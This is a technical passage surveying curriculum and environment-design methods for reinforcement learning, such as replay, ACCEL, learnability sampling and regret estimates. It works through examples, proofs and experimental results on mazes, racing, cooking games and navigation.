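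Suppose three stored scenarios have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, h leaves the scores unchanged and β is 1. By score alone, their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If they last came up 1, 3 and 16 draws ago and τ is 0.1, the probabilities become 54.5%, 28.5% and 17%. The adjustment matters because each score describes an earlier version of the policy. Without it, the third scenario's score might stay low indefinitely, even if the policy had forgotten how to solve that scenario.

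The original method also trains on the new random scenarios, and Jiang and colleagues show that this weakens the guarantee. In the earlier example with policies P1 and P2, suppose a share p of training uses the highest-regret maze, B, and the rest uses randomly drawn mazes. P2 has the higher average return in this mixture only if p is above about 10%. Below that, training favours P1, although its largest regret is 1 and P2's is 0.2.

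More generally, let D be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, the policy's largest regret is at most 2D(1 − p) above the smallest achievable value. To see why, let π be the equilibrium policy, θ the adversary's scenario and π* the minimax regret policy. In the training mixture, π does at least as well as π*. It is ahead by at most D on the random part, so it is behind by at most D(1 − p)/p in θ. Since the regret of π is largest in θ, its largest regret is at most D(1 − p)/p above the regret of π* in θ. If p is at least 1/2, D(1 − p)/p is no larger than 2D(1 − p). If p is smaller, 2D(1 − p) exceeds D, and no regret can be larger than D.

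With returns between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.2 when 90% of training uses the adversary's scenarios. When only half does, the bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing. Robust replay sets p to 1 by never updating the policy on new random scenarios, which strengthens the guarantee but leaves the policy less data to learn from. As with PAIRED, the guarantee applies only at equilibrium and only if the adversary can find the highest-regret scenario, and a buffer filled by random draws may not contain that scenario.

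Jiang and colleagues report that robust replay transferred better than the original method to human-designed mazes and to Formula 1 tracks in the racing simulator. Robust replay had trained only on random tracks, but the ones it selected had more difficult turns than average and looked more like real circuits. Adding a replay buffer to PAIRED also improved its results and restored the complexity of its racing tracks. One reason is that a buffer can switch to a different stored scenario immediately, while a generator has to learn to build it.

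Replay can only reuse scenarios that the random generator has already drawn. A million mazes from the earlier ten-by-ten generator would include about 29 in which a given row forms a wall with a single gap. The chance that any of the million has such walls in two given rows is about 1 in 1,200. Replay can use the 29 mazes many times, but it can't combine two of them into a new one.

### Editing stored scenarios

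Parker-Holder and colleagues extend robust replay with an editor. Their method is ACCEL, for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels:

1. Fill part of the buffer with scenarios from the generator, which may be very simple, such as empty rooms.
2. Replay a stored scenario and update the policy on the results.
3. Make a few random changes to a copy of it, for example by adding or removing obstacles or moving the goal.
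4. Run the policy in the edited copy without updating it, and store the copy if its score is high enough.
5. From time to time, draw and score a fresh scenario from the generator, as in robust replay.

The method assumes that scenarios a few edits apart have similar regret. If so, editing one high-regret maze can produce many more. A maze with a single-gap wall can gain another wall over several rounds if the mazes along the way also have high regret. If regret rose only once the new wall was complete, the program would discard the half-built versions and probably never reach the finished one. The assumption doesn't always hold, because one obstacle placed in the only gap makes a maze unsolvable and reduces its regret to zero.

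In the maze experiments of Parker-Holder and colleagues, ACCEL began with empty rooms and soon produced mazes with more obstacles and longer solutions than any other method did. The researchers tested the policies after 20,000 updates, or about 350 million simulated steps. ACCEL did at least as well as the next best method in almost every test maze, and it did particularly well in Labyrinth and Maze.

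Across all test mazes, ACCEL's interquartile mean success rate was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for robust replay. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so it leaves out the worst quarter and is a poor measure of rare failures. Parker-Holder and colleagues took the PAIRED results from Jiang and colleagues, who had stopped training after 250 million steps and about 30,000 updates, so the comparison with PAIRED is less exact than the one with robust replay.

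ACCEL also needed far less computation than POET, which trains a population of agents. On the two-legged walker, ACCEL reached terrain of similar complexity with less than 0.05% of POET's simulated steps, using a single graphics processor. It produces one policy for all terrain, while a designer who uses POET must choose which agent to deploy.

ACCEL edits a scenario straight after replaying it, whether or not the policy has mastered it. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) propose moving to a harder version only when the average return passes a threshold. Their method, PATH, requires the designer to specify which changes make a scenario harder. It follows many random sequences of these changes and abandons a sequence if the policy stays stuck for too long. After a set number of sequences, it favours scenarios with high estimated regret.

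Liu and Chen delay the use of regret because it doesn't help to choose between scenarios early in training, when almost all of them have high regret. Concentrating on a few at that stage would leave much of the space unexplored. Later, random sequences mostly revisit scenarios that the policy has mastered, and regret helps to find the ones it hasn't. Liu and Chen report better robustness than ACCEL and replay in mazes and on the two-legged walker.

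### When random scenarios are enough

Domain randomization scored 0% in the 2020 mazes, but it does better in some later comparisons, such as those with the easier terrain ranges of Gilewicz and colleagues and the hand-designed mazes of Rutherford and colleagues. An adversary adds less when a generator already produces plenty of solvable scenarios of useful difficulty.

A designer can vary the task as well as the environment. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) defines a scenario as an instruction paired with a layout of rooms. An instruction might be "go to a ball, then go to a red square". If a program draws the instruction and layout independently, most pairs are impossible, for example because the layout has no red square. The paper's method, ATLAS, applies robust replay or ACCEL to the pairs, and the edits can change either the instruction or the layout.

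ATLAS can also use partial progress. Suppose the agent reaches the ball but never finds the red square. One edit keeps the layout and shortens the instruction to "go to a ball", which the agent has shown to be possible. Another creates a scenario that begins where the agent stopped, with only the red square left to reach. This scenario is easier than the original, unless there is no red square, which makes it impossible.

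Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained five policies per method and tested them on a large random sample of problems and on 150 hand-designed ones. Policies trained with domain randomization solved almost none of the random sample. Replay and ACCEL had similar average success on that sample, but ACCEL did better on the worst cases for most definitions of "worst". On the hand-designed problems, both reached about the same final success rate, but ACCEL reached it faster. A version of ACCEL that began with one room, one object and a one-step instruction also did well, so the edits alone could produce complex problems.

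The size of the gap depends on how the random baseline draws its pairs. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a simple alternative that draws the layout first and then a task that mentions only objects in it. This makes solvable pairs more common without any adaptation, although an object may still be out of reach. The main experiments used independent draws to study the case where solvable pairs are rare.

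All of these experiments, including those with robots and racing cars, took place in simulation, as did Koprulu and colleagues' work on driving. The results are therefore evidence that policies can transfer from some simulated scenarios to others, but they don't show how a policy trained on high-regret scenarios would handle the friction, delays and sensor faults of a physical machine.

### Scenarios that include other agents

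In a competitive game, difficulty depends on the opponent as well as the environment. *MAESTRO* (2023) extends regret-based selection to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It keeps a population of opponents, each with its own buffer of environments. It measures the policy's regret in a new environment against a particular opponent and stores the environment in that opponent's buffer. Training then uses the pairs of opponent and environment with the highest regret.

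Choosing the opponent and the environment separately can miss the pair with the highest regret. Suppose the policy's regret against opponent X is 0.4 on track 1 and 0.9 on track 2, and its regret against opponent Y is 0.8 on track 1 and 0.1 on track 2. X has the higher average across tracks, and track 1 has the higher average across opponents. Choosing each by its average therefore selects X on track 1, where regret is 0.4, and misses X on track 2, where it is 0.9. Samvelyan looked for this pattern in estimates of regret from two games, laser tag and car racing, and his examples showed it too.

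*MAESTRO* reports better results than several strong baselines in both laser tag and racing, and proves a minimax regret guarantee at equilibrium. As training went on, its arenas had more walls and its tracks had more sharp turns.

When a policy is trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, the designer may already have a fixed set of partners and not need to generate any. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compares weighting all partners in such a set equally, giving more weight to those with whom the policy gets low returns, and giving more weight to those with whom it has high regret.

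The rules were tested in two games. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Both get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a cooking game, two players deliver soup in a small kitchen, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The table shows results with partners not in the training set.

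| Training rule | Dilemma: lowest return | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average return | Cooking: lowest return | Cooking: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 3.00 | 9.00 | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Minimax regret | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| Equal weights | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151 | 34 | 327 |

In the dilemma, where Villin and colleagues could calculate everything exactly, each worst-case rule did best on its own measure. The worst partner by return is one who always defects, since no policy can get more than 3 in total against them. The worst-case-return rule therefore trained the policy almost entirely against constant defection, and it never learnt what to do with a partner willing to cooperate. This is a milder form of the drift to unsolvable mazes, because the policy can still learn a little from a partner who always defects.

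In the cooking game, the worst-case rule had a higher average return than minimax regret. Its largest regret was also higher, but the difference was within the statistical error of three training runs. On a separate benchmark set of partners, its largest regret was lower, at 118 against 187 for minimax regret. Villin and colleagues suggest that minimax regret did worse because their estimates of the best achievable return were too rough. They obtained these estimates by training a separate policy for 10 million steps in each scenario. Each kitchen had ten scenarios with different partners and one in which the policy played with a copy of itself, so the estimates took about 110 million steps per kitchen, compared with 40 million for the main policy.

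The result depends on Villin and colleagues' assumption that the policy's behaviour makes some difference to the return with every partner. When this holds and the best return takes a lot of computation to estimate, the worst-case rule can be the better choice in practice.

They also prove a guarantee for new partners who resemble the training partners. Suppose that in every situation, a new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than ε in total. The largest regret of the minimax regret policy then rises by less than ε · T² · r, where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest reward in one round. In the dilemma experiment, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and r was 5, so the bound on the rise was 22.5. Regret in that game cannot exceed 15, so the bound gives no protection there. The largest regret actually rose from 3.79 to 4.35.

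### How a changing curriculum can destabilize learning

Even when an adversary chooses good scenarios, the network may have become worse at learning from them. Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied this problem in Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics puzzles built from shapes, joints and thrusters. They mainly examined prioritized level replay, using small, medium and large puzzles and two billion simulated steps.

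The difficulty involves the critic, the part of the network that predicts the return. Training uses its predictions to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In reinforcement learning, these predictions always have to adjust to a changing policy, and with an adaptive curriculum they also have to adjust to a changing mix of scenarios. Obando-Ceron and colleagues observed that the network's weights kept growing during training. Updates of the same size have less effect on larger weights, since an adjustment of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. In the large puzzles, the critic also became worse at telling promising situations from poor ones, and the network's internal features became more alike.

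These faults affect which scenarios replay chooses, because it scores them using the critic's errors. A scenario can keep a high score because the critic predicts badly there, even if the policy is no longer improving. In the large puzzles, replay kept favouring scenarios where the policy rarely succeeded.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether the network was part of the problem by changing how it learned while keeping the rule for choosing scenarios the same. They used weight clipping, which keeps every weight within fixed limits. They also had the critic predict probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single number, which makes it less sensitive to large errors. Together, these changes raised success rates and returns under replay, ACCEL and a method that selects scenarios by success rate. In the large puzzles, weight clipping alone accounted for most of the gain.

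The effect grew with longer training. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues extended replay on the small puzzles from two to five billion steps, the original network's return fell while the stabilized network's return continued to rise. Stopping the comparison at two billion steps could lead to a different conclusion about replay. Stabilized networks also kept more of their skill on medium puzzles after training moved back to small ones.

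The same changes helped under domain randomization, where the distribution of scenarios stays fixed. So an adaptive curriculum can't be the only cause of the decline, though it may make it worse. The experiments used one benchmark and one learning algorithm, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have shown that growing weights cause the poor results. But when a policy stops improving on high-scoring scenarios, the problem may be the network rather than the scenarios, and weight clipping is an easy way to check.

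## Estimating regret, and choosing by learnability instead

Computing a scenario's exact regret requires knowing the best return achievable in it. In most simulators, the only way to find that return is to train a separate policy for the scenario, as Villin and colleagues did in the cooking game. A replay buffer may hold thousands of scenarios and keep taking in new ones, so Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call finding the optimal policy intractable. Most methods instead approximate regret from past returns in the scenario and the critic's predictions.

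### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

Let V(o_t) be the critic's prediction, at step t, of the return still to come. After each step, the program can compute how wrong this prediction was:

δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t),

where r_t is the reward at step t. The error is positive when the step turned out better than the critic predicted. Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the errors from step t onward, with smaller weights on later ones. It sets negative totals to zero, then averages over the T steps of the episode:

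PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k, 0).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses R_max, the highest return that any run has achieved in the scenario so far:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t)).

Suppose an episode has three steps, the critic predicts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and the agent reaches the goal on the last step for a reward of 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the errors are −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The weighted totals from each step onward are 0.15, 0.5 and 0.2, so PVL is 0.28. R_max is 1, so MaxMC is the average of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, or 0.43.

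If the agent instead fails on the last step and gets no reward, the last error becomes −0.8, the totals become −0.1, 0 and −0.8, and PVL is zero. MaxMC is still 0.43 if an earlier run solved the scenario. If no run ever has, R_max is 0 and MaxMC is −0.57. The true regret is the same for both endings because it depends on the policy's average return, not on one run. For a policy that succeeds half the time, it is 0.5.

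PVL is high when a run goes better than the critic predicted. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes PVL a poor match for regret, because challenging scenarios tend to go worse than predicted. If the policy always fails and the critic correctly predicts a return of 0, every prediction error is zero, so PVL is also zero, even though the regret may be 1.

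MaxMC depends on at least one run having gone well, which is least likely in the hardest scenarios. Mead and colleagues note that it also works only when the reward comes at the end, because it compares the return of a whole episode with a prediction of the reward still to come. Suppose an agent collects all ten coins in a room, one per step. Halfway through, R_max is 10 and the critic correctly predicts 5 more, so MaxMC gives a gap of 5 even though the regret is zero.

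Errors in the critic also distort both scores, and the critic can't be accurate when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Suppose two equally common mazes look identical from the start, and the policy solves one every time and the other 40% of the time. The best possible prediction at the start is 0.7 in both. If the agent has solved each maze at least once, the first term of MaxMC is 0.3 in both, while the true regrets are 0 and 0.6.

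### What the estimates select in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether these scores pick out scenarios that the policy can learn from. They measured this by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate in the scenario. They took the formula from Tzannetos and colleagues and interpreted it as expected improvement, since p is the chance of a successful run to learn from and 1 − p is the room left to improve. The formula also gives the variance of the outcome when success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

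A simple case shows why learning might be fastest at intermediate success rates. Suppose training adjusts a single number x, and the policy succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope is p(1 − p), so a small increase in x improves the success rate most when p is 0.5, and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1. Tzannetos and colleagues proved for two simple learning settings that picking the scenario with the highest learnability gives the greatest expected improvement at each step.

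Rutherford and colleagues ran the test in JaxNav, a simulator they built in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal across an 11-by-11-metre map. The robot receives laser scans, its own speed and the direction of the goal, but not the whole map. They ran their best policy trained by replay with MaxMC on random maps and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the policy on these maps again and compared the scores with the success rates.

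MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly positively with success rate, although true regret falls as success rises. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that maps the policy had already mastered often scored as high as those it was still learning. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that poor value estimates caused these results, because the robot sees too little to predict its return. They didn't test this explanation separately, for example by giving the critic the whole map.

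A slight correlation for one policy in one simulator is weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that the approximations track success rate instead of regret. The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence. The table shows averages over training in three runs. Its last two rows come from Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which picks maps from a random sample by learnability.

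| Maps | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer, PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| Replay buffer, MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| SFL, whole random sample | 69% | 0.01 |
| SFL, selected maps | 59% | 0.22 |

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average regret in the ACCEL buffer with MaxMC is at most 0.03. The buffer is meant to hold high-regret maps, but the policy almost always solved the maps in it. These maps were even easier than SFL's random sample, though the figures for that sample came from a different policy.

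### Sampling for Learnability

SFL needs neither a critic nor a record of past returns to score a scenario. By default, it works like this:

1. Draw 5,000 random scenarios and run the current policy in each, without updating it.
2. Compute p(1 − p) for each scenario and keep the 1,000 with the highest values.
3. Train for 50 updates on batches of 256 scenarios, half from this set and half newly drawn at random.
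4. Return to step 1.

The settings vary by simulator. In JaxNav, training worked better with a set of only 100 maps and no random maps. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that harder tasks may need more practice on each map.

They compared SFL with domain randomization, replay and, where it applied, ACCEL in four domains:

- In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success, but SFL did better on the worst maps over a wide range of percentages, as measured by CVaR of success.
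- In JaxNav with four robots, where the score adds up p(1 − p) over the robots, SFL did best on both random and hand-designed maps. The other adaptive methods didn't beat domain randomization there.
- In Minigrid, the standard maze simulator of this field, SFL had a clear lead only on the worst mazes.
- In XLand-Minigrid, where each scenario has its own rules and goal, SFL beat replay and domain randomization in the same computing time, both on average and on the worst scenarios.

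SFL differs from the other methods in more than its score, so Rutherford and colleagues also swapped the scores. Replay and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL. The score therefore accounts for at least part of the difference in performance.

The exact shape of the score seems to matter less than excluding scenarios with a success rate of 0 or 1. Giving all other scenarios the same score still beat all the older adaptive methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by less than p(1 − p) did. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did slightly better than one that peaked at 0.5, and one that peaked at 0.99 did badly.

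The most informative comparison is with regret itself. In JaxNav with one robot, Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure with 1 − p as the score and allowed only solvable maps, where 1 − p is close to the true regret. This version matched SFL on both the worst maps and the hand-designed ones, and no other method did. When they also allowed unsolvable maps, it did poorly, because unsolvable maps get the highest possible score of 1. The results in this domain are therefore evidence against PVL and MaxMC, but not against regret.

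Other methods have since adopted learnability. These findings led *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* to use it as the score for choosing environments. Learnability in its original form requires every run to end in success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic environments.

### Scenarios that the policy never solves

In a solvable scenario where success earns 1 and failure 0, regret and learnability compare as follows:

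| Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Learnability is the same for a scenario where the policy fails 95% of the time and one where it fails 5% of the time, but regret is 19 times as high in the first. A solvable scenario where the policy always fails has the highest possible regret and zero learnability. In practice, estimated learnability can be zero even when the policy occasionally solves the scenario. If its success rate is 5%, an estimate from ten runs has a 60% chance of including only failures.

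In the earlier example, policy P1 always succeeds in mazes of kind A and always fails in the solvable B and the unsolvable C. Its learnability is zero in all three, so choosing by learnability would not favor training on B, even though P1's regret there is 1. Learnability also ignores how well a policy succeeds. P2 always reaches the goal in A, so its learnability there is zero, but it takes a slow route and has a regret of 0.1.

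Leaving out unsolved scenarios saves effort on impossible ones, which a designer often can't identify, and on ones the policy isn't ready for. If the only reward is for reaching the goal and every run fails, the returns are all 0 and don't show which actions were better. A solvable scenario may become learnable later. For example, a policy that practises on mazes with three turns may start to solve some with five, and SFL will detect this because it regularly draws and scores a new random sample.

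The omission becomes a safety problem when training on easier scenarios doesn't prepare the agent for the unsolved one. Suppose a delivery robot handles every ordinary corridor but always fails when a closed fire door blocks its route, because it has never learnt to press the button that opens the door. No other scenario requires the button, so the robot's success rate at closed fire doors stays at zero however much it practises elsewhere, and choosing by learnability never selects those scenarios. If they are rare in the random sample, the robot's average success rate will still be high.

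High regret would show that the fire doors are a problem, but training on them might not solve it if the robot never presses the button by accident. The designer could add easier scenarios that start beside the button, provide demonstrations, or reward partial progress. To know this is worthwhile, the designer needs evidence that the scenario can be solved, such as a route found by a search algorithm, or a success by another agent, a person, or the same policy after a hint.

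Partial rewards may explain why exact regret did well in JaxNav. The robot gets a small reward for each step closer to the goal and a penalty for collisions, so even a failed run gives some information about which actions were better. If the policy couldn't learn from failure, a score of 1 − p would probably be a poor choice, because it ranks solvable maps with no successes highest.

Choosing by learnability also gives up the minimax regret guarantee. The regret game is zero-sum. With learnability, a policy that improves its success rate from 0.2 to 0.4 also raises the adversary's score from 0.16 to 0.24, while a policy that fails everywhere reduces that score to zero. Low learnability across the scenario space therefore doesn't show that a policy is robust. SFL's good results on the worst mazes and maps suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in those simulators, but unlike a proof, these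 test results don't extend to other scenario spaces.

### A training game that provably converges

Dennis and colleagues proved what holds if training reaches equilibrium, but not that it ever does. Monette and colleagues change the game so that they can prove convergence. Their adversary has a fixed list of N scenarios and gives each a probability y_i. The policy and the adversary then play

min_π max_y [Σ_i y_i · Regret(π, θ_i) + α · H(y)],

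where H(y) = −Σ_i y_i ln y_i is the entropy of the probabilities. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal, so the adversary has to balance high regret against variety, and α sets the balance.

For a given policy, the adversary does best by making y_i proportional to exp(Regret_i/α). P2's regret is 0.1 in A, 0.2 in B and 0 in C. With α = 0.05, the adversary would choose A 12% of the time, B 87% and C 2%. Without the entropy term, it would always choose B, then switch abruptly to A as soon as the policy had more regret there. The entropy term makes the shift gradual, and the convergence proof relies on that.

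In each round, the program updates the policy on sampled scenarios, scores the whole list and moves the probabilities towards the adversary's best choice. The adversary learns much faster than the policy, so its probabilities stay nearly up to date with the policy. Monette and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies produced during training is approximately stationary, meaning no small change to its parameters would lower its worst-case objective by much. Halving the tolerance for this approximation can multiply the number of rounds needed by up to 16.

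This guarantee is weaker than minimax regret. A stationary policy may be only a local optimum, and a very different policy might have much lower regret. The result covers only the N scenarios on the list, and it assumes that the best return in each is available to the program. The entropy term can also raise the objective above the largest regret by as much as α · ln N, so the objective only approximates the worst case. With α = 0.05 and 4,000 scenarios, that is 0.41, a large amount when returns lie between 0 and 1.

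In most of their experiments, Monette and colleagues use a version that also departs from the theory. It replaces low-scoring scenarios on the list with new ones, trains the policy with a standard algorithm that the proof doesn't cover, and can score scenarios by learnability, for which they have no convergence result.

Where results aren't simply success or failure, the learnability score starts from the standard deviation of the returns in a scenario. The standard deviation alone was not enough, because in several domains the returns also varied a lot in scenarios where the policy did very badly. The score is therefore the standard deviation multiplied by a bell curve centred on the average return over the whole list of scenarios, which lowers the score of scenarios that are much easier or harder than average.

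Across ten runs per method, which score worked best depended on the domain and the test. In XLand-Minigrid, the new method clearly beat earlier ones on average, but only with learnability. In Craftax, the survival game, the extended version of learnability beat the best earlier method, and worked about equally well in the new method and in SFL. On the worst scenarios, the results in these two domains were much the same. In Minigrid, the new method with exact regret did far better on the worst mazes than anything else, including the same method with learnability.

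In XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, Monette and colleagues had to use PVL in place of exact regret, so those results show only that learnability beats a poor estimate of regret. The Minigrid result is harder to reconcile with the argument that the agent learns nothing from unsolved scenarios, because the agent there gets no reward for partial progress. The entropy term may explain this result, since it keeps mazes with moderate regret in training alongside the hardest ones. Their finding that exact regret did not improve ordinary replay, which has no entropy term, supports this explanation.

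### Adding prediction errors to the estimate

A better estimate might make regret usable where nobody can compute it. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) train a second network to predict what will happen after each action, and add its average error to PVL. They reason that regret depends partly on how well the agent can foresee the consequences of its actions, which PVL doesn't measure.

The method also gives credit to a scenario if training on it seems to help with others. This measure, co-learnability, is the average fall in the estimated difficulty of the scenarios that come up in the next round. Every scenario trained in the same round gets the same credit, so the measure doesn't show which of them helped. The rest of the method follows ACCEL.

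Cho and colleagues tested the policies on twelve mazes, with ten runs per method. After 10,000 updates, TRACED had an average success rate of 66%, compared with 54% for ACCEL, 45% for robust replay and 23% for domain randomization. After 20,000 updates, robust replay reached 65% and ACCEL 60%. TRACED therefore needed about half as much training as robust replay for a similar success rate, and each update took only slightly longer than with ACCEL. Cho and colleagues don't report TRACED at 20,000 updates because, in a single long run, the results of both TRACED and ACCEL fluctuated after convergence. It is therefore unclear whether TRACED ends up with better policies or only learns faster.

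Most of the gain came from the prediction error. In a separate comparison with five runs each, the full method reached 70%, the version without co-learnability 65% and ACCEL 49%. Co-learnability without the prediction error reached only 40%. But giving the prediction error 100 times its usual weight reduced success to 7%.

Prediction error can be high for reasons unrelated to regret. No network can predict random events such as gusts of wind, so a scenario that contains them keeps a high score even when the policy does as well as possible. Cho and colleagues' experiments support their method better than their theorem does. They offer a theorem that their estimate has a smaller worst-case error than PVL, but the proof treats an upper limit on the missing part of regret as if it were the missing part itself. If the limit is 0.3 and the missing part is zero, adding 0.3 makes the estimate worse.

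Cho and colleagues also compared TRACED with SFL in multi-robot JaxNav, and the two methods did about equally well on average and on the worst maps. The comparison used three runs per method and about a fifth of the original training time, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

### Maximised negative advantage and DEGen

Mead and colleagues observe that a failed run can show how much better the agent could have done. In the failed episode described earlier, the critic's prediction went from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.8 before the agent failed. If the environment is deterministic and the critic is right, a policy can get at least 0.8 by repeating the agent's first two steps and continuing as usual from there. The regret is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

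Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), makes a similar comparison from every step of the episode. Let E_t(n) be the reward collected in the n steps after step t, plus the critic's discounted prediction at that point. The program computes

G_t(n) = max_{0≤m≤n} E_t(m) − E_t(n),

which is how far the expected return has fallen from its peak. It then averages over n, with weights (1 − λ)λ^n, and over t. With λ = 0.5, MNA is 0.24 for the failed episode and 0.01 for the successful one. PVL gave the opposite ranking, with 0 for the failure and 0.28 for the success.

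MNA can give a misleadingly high score when the critic is too optimistic. If a dead end looks like a shortcut, the critic predicts a high return and the policy then fails, which can happen even in an unsolvable maze. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero in any scenario that the policy hasn't yet solved. As a result, MNA, like learnability, misses solvable scenarios that the policy hasn't solved, although one lucky success is enough to lift the zero score.

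They combine MNA with a learned generator called DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation). Unlike PAIRED's adversary, DEGen builds squares only as they come into the agent's view, and it gets part of the score after each step. This makes it easier to learn which placements mattered.

The tests used ordinary Minigrid mazes and mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random locked-door mazes, the agent can reach the goal without the key, but all the locked-door test mazes required it. The table shows average success rates on eight hand-designed mazes of each kind, from eight runs per method.

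| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% |
| Replay, PVL | 75% | 3% |
| Replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% |
| Replay, MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% |

In the key mazes, replay with PVL or MaxMC did much worse than random selection, which supports Rutherford and colleagues' criticism of both scores. Replay with MNA did better than SFL. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability misses something because it depends only on whether a run succeeded, not on what happened during the run.

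DEGen's advantage was greatest in large mazes. When the training mazes measured 21 by 21 squares instead of 13 by 13, it solved 80% of the key tests, compared with 43% for replay and 31% for ACCEL, all with MNA. But DEGen takes about four times as long to train as replay. Mead and colleagues gave all methods the same number of policy updates, so these results don't show how well replay would do with four times as many. DEGen also requires knowing which parts of a scenario the agent can see, which is simple to determine in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or for a physical robot.

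Results from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, reverse part of this ranking. On twenty puzzles made for people, ACCEL with MaxMC had an average success rate of about 52%, well above ACCEL with MNA and about level with DEGen. SFL averaged 2%, and domain randomization solved none. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a puzzle unsolvable, and Mead and colleagues think many of the solvable ones are hard. A random sample would then contain few puzzles that a beginner solves half the time, so SFL has few useful puzzles to select. ACCEL can add or remove one box at a time, which creates puzzles of intermediate difficulty that the random generator rarely produces.

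### What the disagreement turns on

Most of the evidence for learnability comes from comparisons with PVL and MaxMC. Exact regret tied with learnability in JaxNav and beat it on the worst mazes in Minigrid. If a designer can compute the best return, these results give little reason to prefer learnability to exact regret. Otherwise, the designer has to choose between learnability and an estimate of regret that may be worse than random selection, as PVL was in the key mazes.

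How well learnability works also depends on the scenario space. It works well when a random generator supplies enough scenarios of intermediate difficulty and practice on those leads to the harder ones. In Sokoban, random generation supplies too few of them, and in the case of the robot at the fire door, practice on them doesn't lead to the harder scenarios. A better estimate of regret doesn't necessarily help the robot either, because MaxMC and MNA also score a scenario highly only after at least one success.

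Learnability describes where the current policy is likely to improve next, while regret describes how far it still falls short of optimal. A designer could therefore train on scenarios with high learnability but deploy the policy only once its regret is low in every solvable test scenario. The key mazes would be a good place to compare this combination with training on exact regret, because a search algorithm could compute the shortest route through the key and the door. Mead and colleagues used only estimates of regret in those mazes, and Monette and colleagues computed exact regret only in mazes without keys.

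## Regret that training cannot reduce

The robot at the fire door could learn to press the button if it got the right experience. But in some scenarios no experience helps, because the agent can't observe what it needs to know. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is to the left of the junction in one maze and to the right in the other, but the agent can't see it, so the mazes look identical. Reaching the goal earns 1, and turning the wrong way earns −1.

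Suppose the agent turns left with probability q. Its expected return is 2q − 1 in one maze and 1 − 2q in the other, while the best return in each is 1. Its regrets are therefore 2(1 − q) and 2q. These add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when q = 1/2. This regret is called irreducible because no single policy can remove it when scenarios that need different actions look the same to the agent.

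Unlike excess loss in supervised learning, regret includes such unavoidable losses, because the comparison policy can differ from one maze to the next. For any distribution P over scenarios, the average regret of a policy π is the sum of two parts:

[max_π′ Σ P(θ)V(π′, θ) − Σ P(θ)V(π, θ)] + [Σ P(θ) max_π″ V(π″, θ) − max_π′ Σ P(θ)V(π′, θ)].

The first bracketed term is how far π falls short of the best single policy for the mixture, and training on P can reduce it. The rest is irreducible. When the two T-mazes are equally common, every policy averages 0, so the reducible part is always 0 and the irreducible part is 1. If the goal is on the left in 90% of cases, a policy that always turns left averages 0.8, and the irreducible part falls to 0.2.

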